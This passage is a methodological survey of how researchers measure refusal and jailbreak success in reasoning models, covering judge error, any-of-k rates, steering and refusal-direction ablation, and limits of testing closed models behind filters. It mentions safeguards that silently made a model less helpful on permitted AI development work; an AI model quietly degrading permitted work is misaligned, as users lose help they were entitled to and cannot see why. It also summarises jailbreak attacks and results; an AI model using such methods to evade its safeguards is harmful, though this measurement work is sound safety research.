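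In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This accuracy is enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to compare two models whose risks differ by a factor of two.

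These tests mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can compute from the model's token probabilities without sampling. This doesn't work for a reasoning model, because the probability of an answer depends on the CoT and there are too many possible CoTs to sum over. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Repeating that test on a reasoning model would take at least a million CoTs, although they suggest reducing the number by dropping prompts that are unlikely to have the highest probabilities.

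Sampling also biases the forecast upward, because the forecast relies on the ten highest probabilities in the sample. If 1,000 prompts each had a true compliance probability of 1% and were sampled 100 times, the highest observed rate would typically be 5% or 6%. Drawing new samples for the top prompts would correct this bias. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and more sampling can't correct the forecast if they don't. An attacker who uses each refusal to rewrite the request violates that assumption, as well as the any-of-k rate's assumption that attempts are independent.

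## How scoring errors change the result

Every rate so far depends on a judge, the rule or model that labels each output as refusal or compliance. Drawing more samples makes a rate more precise but doesn't correct a judge that consistently mislabels the same kind of output. More samples can even increase the error in an any-of-100 measure, where one output wrongly labelled as compliance is enough to change a prompt's result.

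### Keyword lists, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest judge checks each output for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts an output with none of them as compliance. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same label to the same text, but it can't distinguish a useful answer from an irrelevant one. It also misses refusals that use other wording. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, Distill-Llama-8B declined a request about illegal firearms by calling it a sensitive topic and turning to the legal and ethical issues.

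A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Some classifiers check for a specific harmful behaviour, while safety filters such as Llama Guard check for harmful content in general. An output can be offensive without answering the request, so harmful content is not quite the same as compliance.

The most flexible judges are language models that follow a written rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced the one that Yamaguchi and colleagues used. The judge decides whether the output refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

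score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses from four chat models. On a 0-to-1 scale, a keyword list scored responses 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for the StrongREJECT rubric. The keyword list also ranked the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric's.

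Their explanation is that jailbreaks often make a model more willing to answer but less capable of answering well. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so differences in its scores should reflect only ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. Steering and ablation could also make answers worse, and a judge that checks only for refusal would then overrate them.

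Newer judges still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It scored 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. Another judge was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 65% of the responses it labelled successful were correctly labelled, because most responses in that set were failures. All the responses came from chat models, so these figures may not hold for reasoning models.

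### One attack, three success rates

The choice of judge can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. The judges were a keyword list, a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of model and request that each judge counted as a success.

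| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

For the translation attack, 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword list counted them as successful attacks. The classifier and the rubric also gave different results, and neither was always stricter. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate their rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, against human labels. They also used the same model to write the persuasion prompts, which may have inflated that attack's score.

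They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack and drew 100 outputs for each at a temperature of 0.8. With one output per request, none of the three judges had found a success. With 100, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One author's informal check by hand put it at about 42%, which suggests that the rubric was close, although one person's subjective judgment is a rough standard.

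### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Researchers can correct a measured rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 outputs by hand to choose a judge for their steering experiments. A keyword list correctly labelled every compliant output but only 36% of the refusals. They chose a Llama Guard classifier, which correctly labelled 88% of the compliant outputs and 84% of the refusals. The reported accuracies imply a sample of 25 compliant outputs and 25 refusals.

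The 88% is the classifier's sensitivity and the 84% its specificity. If the true compliance rate is θ, the expected observed rate is

observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, with an interval that also allows for uncertainty about the judge. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

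[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

where p is the observed rate from n outputs, a is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ compliant outputs, and b is the specificity estimated from m₀ refusals. The next table applies their method, including small-sample adjustments, to the steering results.

| Condition | Reported | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoT, no steering | 0% | −22% | Entirely below 0% |
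| Original CoT, steering | 39% | 32% | 8–51% |
| No CoT, steering | 70% | 75% | 57–99% |
| Steered CoT, steering | 94% | 108% | 92–100% |
| Steered CoT, no steering | 48% | 44% | 23–64% |

Two of the corrected rates are impossible. A classifier that recognises 88% of compliant outputs should flag about 88 of 100 outputs even if all of them comply, but this one flagged 94. The small sample could explain this, because the 88% comes from 22 correct labels out of 25, which is compatible with a sensitivity of up to 96%.

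With a specificity of 84%, the classifier should have wrongly flagged about 16 of the 100 baseline refusals, but it flagged none. If its error rate were the same on the baseline and labelled refusals, the chance that all four errors would fall among the 25 labelled ones is less than one in 700. The specificity from the labelled sample therefore doesn't seem to apply to the baseline outputs. Yang and colleagues don't say which conditions the 50 labelled outputs came from. They also give the classifier two slightly different names, so the main results could come from another version.

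The classifier's accuracy could also differ between the steered conditions. Yang and colleagues print one answer from steering with the original CoT that they count as compliance. It names a few broad methods and then recommends learning about defence instead. In their examples with a steered CoT, the model does what the user asked. A judge is more likely to mislabel the ambiguous answer, so the corrected 32% isn't necessarily more accurate than the reported 39%.

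If the error rates were the same in every condition, misclassification would make the differences look smaller. The 31-point gap between steering with the original CoT and steering with no CoT would then reflect a true gap of 31/0.72, or 43 points. But error rates that differ between conditions can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the true rate is 40% in two conditions and the judge's sensitivity is 88% in both. If its specificity is 95% in one and 70% in the other, the observed rates are 38% and 53%. Judge error could plausibly reverse the order of the 39% and 48% results, but it would have to vary enormously between conditions to explain the gap between 39% and 94%.

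Comparing different models carries the same risk. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges marked biology answers from two chat models. For the same judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (zero for a judge that guesses) was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Because the correction divides by this number, small errors in it can change the result greatly. In one subject, using a single set of error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. Fiedler studied correctness rather than refusal, but a refusal judge could also make more errors on one model's responses because of their style.

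Yamaguchi and colleagues' four-model comparison relies on a judge without this kind of check. They replaced StrongREJECT's usual judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-OSS-20B and compared the two on 200 outputs, 50 from each tested model. The overall score distributions were similar, which they considered good enough because they never compared scores from different judges. But two judges can have matching distributions and still disagree about individual outputs. GPT-OSS-20B was also one of the four models under test. If it scores some models' answers more generously than others', using it to score every model doesn't remove the bias.

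Researchers can correct for scoring errors by having people label outputs from every model and condition, without telling them which model or condition each output came from. Yang and colleagues' six conditions produced only 600 answers, few enough for people to read them all, which would make the correction unnecessary.

### Two judges, and one judge twice

Agreement between two automated judges is easier to measure than accuracy, but it can look better than it is. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku apply the study's three labels to the same 35,005 outputs from two chat models. They agreed on 89.1%. Most outputs were refusals, however, so two judges that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level:

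κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712), or 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The judges agreed much less about compliance, the label that matters most for a jailbreak study. Claude labelled 2,915 outputs compliant and Llama labelled 1,955. They agreed on 1,417, or 41% of the outputs that at least one judge labelled compliant. Llama labelled 940 of Claude's compliant outputs as outright refusals, while Claude did the reverse six times. For the same outputs, a study would report a compliance rate of 8.3% using Claude and 5.6% using Llama.

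Larsen then kept only the outputs on which the judges agreed, and the share of prompts whose label flipped fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen warns, this 9.3-point fall doesn't measure judge error. Any mistakes the judges share remain in the data, and the removed outputs tend to be borderline ones, which may reflect real changes in the model's behaviour. Removing outputs also leaves fewer per prompt, which alone lowers the flip rate.

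The judge's labels can also vary when the text does not. Larsen ran Claude as the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently each time. When two outputs matched exactly, their labels differed in 0.44% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen2.5 figure implies that about 1.8% of labels differ from the one the judge usually gives. If these errors were spread evenly over all outputs, they would flip 31% of prompts in 20 outputs, but only 26.3% of Qwen2.5 prompts flipped for any reason, so the errors probably cluster on ambiguous outputs. Running the judge at a temperature of zero would remove most of this variation, though the judge could then make the same mistake every time.

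### How false successes build up

False positives accumulate in an any-of-k rate. If a judge wrongly scores a fraction f of refusals as successful jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k refusals is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False positive rate | 1 output | 10 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 98% |

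If each prompt is sampled 100 times and the scorer has a 1% false positive rate, a model that always refuses would appear to comply at least once on 63% of prompts. With one sample per prompt, the measured compliance rate would be only one percentage point too high. In Nguyen and colleagues' repetition experiment, a false positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the 50% success rate measured with the rubric, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Their manual check is the main evidence that most of those successes were real.

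The 4% row is close to the lowest rate Mu measured, but Mu's test sets contained many ambiguous responses, and a plain refusal should be easier to recognise. Errors that cluster on certain prompts also change the result less than the table suggests, because several false successes on one prompt count only once.

Missed compliance matters far less for an any-of-k rate. If a model complies in five of 100 outputs and the judge has an 88% chance of recognising each, it will miss all five only about once in 40,000 cases. Researchers estimating this rate should therefore choose a strict judge and read the outputs it marks as successes. With 100 prompts, 100 outputs each and a 1% false positive rate, they would read only about 100 false successes besides the real ones.

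### Outputs that neither refuse nor comply

A keyword list would usually count a looping, garbled or unfinished output as compliance, while StrongREJECT would usually score it zero, the same as a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished outputs as zero to avoid exaggerating the effect of ablation. That makes sense for measuring harm, since a broken output is of little use to an attacker, but less sense for a refusal rate, because a model that never reaches an answer hasn't refused to give one.

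Excluding broken outputs is no better, because the intervention itself can cause them. GPT-OSS-20B left 2.4% of its outputs unfinished before one of the ablations and 40% after it. The outputs that still finish may come mostly from prompts where the model was more likely to comply anyway. Comparing only finished outputs would then mean using a different mix of prompts before and after the intervention.

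It is better to count broken outputs separately. If 54 of 100 outputs comply, 6 refuse and 40 never finish, the compliance rate is 54%, the refusal rate is 6%, and 90% of the finished outputs comply. These rates measure different things, and readers can calculate all of them from the three counts. The two studies of GPT-OSS-20B are hard to compare partly because they use different counting rules.

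Researchers can rerun unfinished outputs with a higher token limit to see which reach an answer and which are stuck in a loop. Researchers should also run the altered model on harmless requests. If it produces gibberish there too, the intervention has damaged the model in general.

### Whether the judge should read the reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the unmodified Distill-Llama-8B was asked how to break into an official's email account. Its CoT went through several general methods before concluding that this was wrong, and its answer was a plain refusal. A judge that read only the answer would label the output a refusal, but one that also read the CoT might label it harmful.

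To measure refusal, the judge should read only the request and the final answer, as it did in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study. Showing it the CoT can bias the label in either direction, because the reasoning may discuss a harmful method that the answer leaves out or raise ethical objections that the answer ignores. It would also make results harder to interpret in Yang and colleagues' fixed-CoT conditions, where only the answer can change.

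Anyone running an open model can read its reasoning, so the model can reveal harmful information even when its answer is a refusal. Labeling the reasoning separately would record this without changing the refusal rate, and would let researchers count how often a model reveals harmful information in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer.

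## What can be measured on closed reasoning models

A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and lets other people use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface). A judge needs only the request and the final answer to label a refusal, and outsiders have both. They can therefore count refusals in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 much as they would in Distill-Llama-8B. But they can't repeat most of the experiments designed to explain refusal, because they can't access the activations and the developers restrict the CoT and the sampling settings.

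### What the interfaces allow

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, as of 25 November 2026, no setting returns a Claude model's raw CoT. A different model summarizes it, and the newest models return the summary only if the user asks for it. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, which researchers can send back in a later request but can't read or edit. Google's API has a similar feature, the "thought signatures" described by Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*.

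Claude 4.6 and later models also reject any request that supplies the beginning of the reply, so researchers can't use them to repeat the experiment in which Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a model the opening sentence of its CoT. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer is a poor substitute, because several recent models may refuse that request under a separate category called "reasoning extraction", which a researcher could mistake for a refusal of the harmful topic.

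As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave out temperature, top-p and token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Developers can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which lifts the restriction, but a temperature sweep would then measure how these models behave as chat models.

Starting with the version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic's API returns an error for any request to a Claude model that sets a temperature or top-p. Under earlier versions, the newest models accept only their default values, which AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists as a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99.

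These default sampling settings make closed models hard to compare with open ones, which researchers often sample at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The lower settings can exclude a less likely outcome that Claude's settings would allow, so two models with identical logits could have different compliance rates. A fair comparison would run the open model at the closed model's settings.

Google's approach could mislead a researcher more easily, because there may be no error message. According to Schmalbach, a software developer who reports on Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash accept requests that include these settings but ignore the settings. Their entries in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* date from 21 July 2026. A temperature sweep on either model would run normally and show no change in refusal, which a researcher could report as evidence that temperature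 doesn't affect refusal. Sending a harmless creative request many times at temperature zero would expose the problem, since the outputs would vary as much as at 1.0.

### What repeated queries can show

Outsiders can still estimate each prompt's compliance probability and any-of-k rate at the default settings. But they can't tell whether the variation between outputs arises during the reasoning or after it, because each request produces a new chain of thought and only one answer from it.

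Tool use offers a partial way around this on Claude. When the model reasons and then calls a tool, the researcher sends back the model's encrypted reasoning with the tool's result. Sending the same reasoning and result 20 times would give 20 continuations from one fixed beginning. Repeating this with several beginnings would give a nested design, even though the researcher can't read the reasoning.

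This design has two limits. The model can reason again after it receives the tool's result, so the researcher fixes only part of the chain of thought. The design also leaves out every run in which the model refuses before calling a tool, and those runs may account for most of the refusals.

A second laboratory would also have to generate its own beginnings of reasoning. As of 5 December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, encrypted reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If any other account sends it, the API drops it without an error and the model answers without it. A replication that reused the original encrypted reasoning could get different results for this reason alone.

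The length of the hidden reasoning is easier to measure. Anthropic charges for every reasoning token, so subtracting the visible answer's tokens from the billed output tokens estimates the CoT's length. Claude can skip reasoning when a request seems simple, and the response shows whether it did. For prompts that Claude sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, researchers could check whether refusals tend to follow longer or shorter CoTs. Any such pattern would only be a correlation, because the same features of a CoT could affect both its length and its outcome.

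Outsiders can also vary the model's effort setting, from low to maximum. This only weakly tests whether reasoning affects refusal, because on Claude the setting affects the whole response, not only the CoT.

Repeated queries can change the refusal behavior a researcher is trying to measure. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, and has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests may look like a high-risk user. Suppose the probability of compliance is 10% for the first 20 requests and falls to 1% for the next 80 because the account has been flagged. The measured compliance rate is then 2.8%, although the rate for an ordinary user is 10%.

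The any-of-k formula fails here too, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the researcher tests one attack before another, the second will also look weaker than it is. Randomizing the order of requests would spread the effect across both attacks, and plotting compliance against that order would help reveal it.

### What developers report

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, so the comparison mainly reflects the model rather than the filters around it. How much the improvement hinders a persistent user depends on how the failures are spread across requests.

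Suppose both figures are averages over single outputs and every output that isn't a refusal counts as compliance. If GPT-6 Astra always complies with the same 8.5% of requests, its any-of-10 rate is also 8.5%. If it complies with every request 8.5% of the time, the rate is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. These are the lowest and highest values possible with independent attempts:

| Attempts per request | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
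|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 8.5–36% | 41–93% |
| 10 | 8.5–59% | 41–99% |

With up to five attempts, GPT-6 Astra must do better than the older model. From six attempts onwards, the ranges overlap, so the two averages alone don't determine which model does better. The older model could do better only if its failures were concentrated in a fixed group of requests while GPT-6 Astra's were spread evenly, which seems unlikely. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the number of compliant outputs for each request, without revealing the requests.

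Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show that test format matters. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns. A multi-turn test gives the user more chances, as an any-of-k test does, but each message can build on the last reply, so a rate from one test can't be converted into a rate for the other.

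Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives automated safety results as percentage increases or decreases. A change can show whether a model has improved, but not how often it fails. A fall of five percentage points could take the rate of unsafe answers from 50% to 45% or from 6% to 1%. If every request had the same chance of an unsafe answer and the user made ten independent attempts at each, at least one attempt would succeed on almost every request at a rate of 45%, and on about 10% of requests at a rate of 1%.

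Developers also rely on red-teaming, in which experts look for ways past the safeguards. Anthropic concludes from internal and external tests that breaking Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These findings concern how hard it is to find one successful attack and don't provide a compliance probability, which is how often a known request succeeds.

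The hours spent on a failed search give an upper bound on the success rate. If successes arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is exp(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T, so 300 hours without a success would rule out rates above one per 100 hours at 95% confidence. The bound applies only to testers with similar skills and methods, and the rate may rise as they learn.

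An attack that worked once can fail when replayed on the same model, as many did in the *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark, so finding an attack doesn't show how reliably it works. A red-teaming report that counts only successful attacks would leave out this variation.

### The model and the system around it

A deployed model usually has filters around it. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse, and Google (2026) adds safety filters and extra system instructions outside the model. Outsiders' requests pass through all of these, so the refusal rate they measure is that of the whole system, not the model alone.

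If the model complies with probability p and the filters block a fraction s of compliant outputs, the system complies with probability

p(1 − s)

If a model complies 60% of the time and a filter catches 99% of its compliant outputs, the system returns a compliant output 0.6% of the time. A model that complies 6% of the time behind a filter that catches 90% produces the same rate. An outside tester who measures only this rate can't tell that the first model is ten times more likely to comply.

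Two systems with the same one-sample compliance rate can have different rates over repeated attempts, depending on how their filters work. Suppose again that the model complies with every prompt 60% of the time. One filter checks the prompt and always blocks the same 99% of prompts. Another checks each output and independently blocks 99% of the compliant ones. Both systems have a one-sample compliance rate of 0.6%. After 100 attempts per prompt, the first system has given a compliant answer to about 1% of prompts, and the second to about 45%. Real filters probably fall somewhere between these cases, since an output filter is likely to make similar mistakes on similar answers.

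Some systems pass a blocked request to another model. When a biology filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters kept redirecting the tasks to that model. Researchers measuring refusal could easily attribute another model's answers to Fable 5.

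A fallback model can greatly increase the measured compliance rate. In the example where the model complies with 60% of requests and the filter catches 99% of compliant answers, the filter blocks 59.4% of all outputs. If the fallback model complies with 10% of the requests it receives, the compliance rate rises from 0.6% to 6.5%, and about nine in ten compliant answers would come from the fallback model.

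Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure describes ordinary use, and a test set of harmful requests would trigger the filters far more often.

On the Claude API, outsiders can separate some of these outcomes. As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes refusals that carry a label and a category, and the fallback is off unless developers switch it on. With it off, researchers can count labelled refusals separately from those the model writes as ordinary text. AWS's instructions for Fable 5 show that a blocked response can contain partial output, which may reveal whether the model was complying when the filter stopped it.

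An early block still hides what the model would have written. Organisations that Anthropic has verified could learn more by sending the same requests to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 can also return labelled refusals, so the comparison would show how two sets of safeguards differ, not how a model behaves without any.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes some content filters with thresholds that developers can adjust and others that developers can't configure. Running the same prompts at the strictest and most lenient thresholds would measure how much the adjustable filters contribute to refusals. The remaining refusals could still come from either the model or the fixed filters.

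These methods work only if the safeguards are visible. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, June 2026) describes safeguards in Fable 5 that made the model less effective at some AI development work without notifying the user. Anthropic later apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The safeguards covered a narrow subject, but they show that an outsider can mistake a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability. A judge that scores answer quality would record weak compliance, with no sign that a safeguard had caused it.

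### Which questions only developers can answer

Developers have the weights, the full CoTs and control of the filters, so they could run every experiment from the open-model studies on their own models. Outsiders could answer only some of the same questions:

| Question | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| How often does each prompt get a compliant answer? | Measure it for the whole system at default settings |
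| Does refusal change when reasoning is off? | Test models that allow it, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Does temperature affect refusal when the model reasons? | Test only models that still accept the setting |
| Does refusal vary because of the CoT or after it? | Estimate part of the split in tasks with tools |
| Does changing the wording of the CoT change the answer? | Nothing direct |
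| Does ablating a refusal direction remove refusal? | Nothing |

Switching reasoning off is the most useful of these tests, because it needs no access to the CoT. Outsiders could repeat Ri and colleagues' comparison on several closed models with the same prompts. Filters could hide part of the effect if they block the outputs that would have differed. The test can't be run on the most capable models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because they always have reasoning available.

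At least one company already has some of the tools needed to answer the last question in the table. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include classifiers that use the model's activations to detect misuse in cybersecurity. Detecting misuse this way doesn't show that changing the activations would remove refusal, but a developer that can record activations at this scale could also compute a refusal direction and test it.
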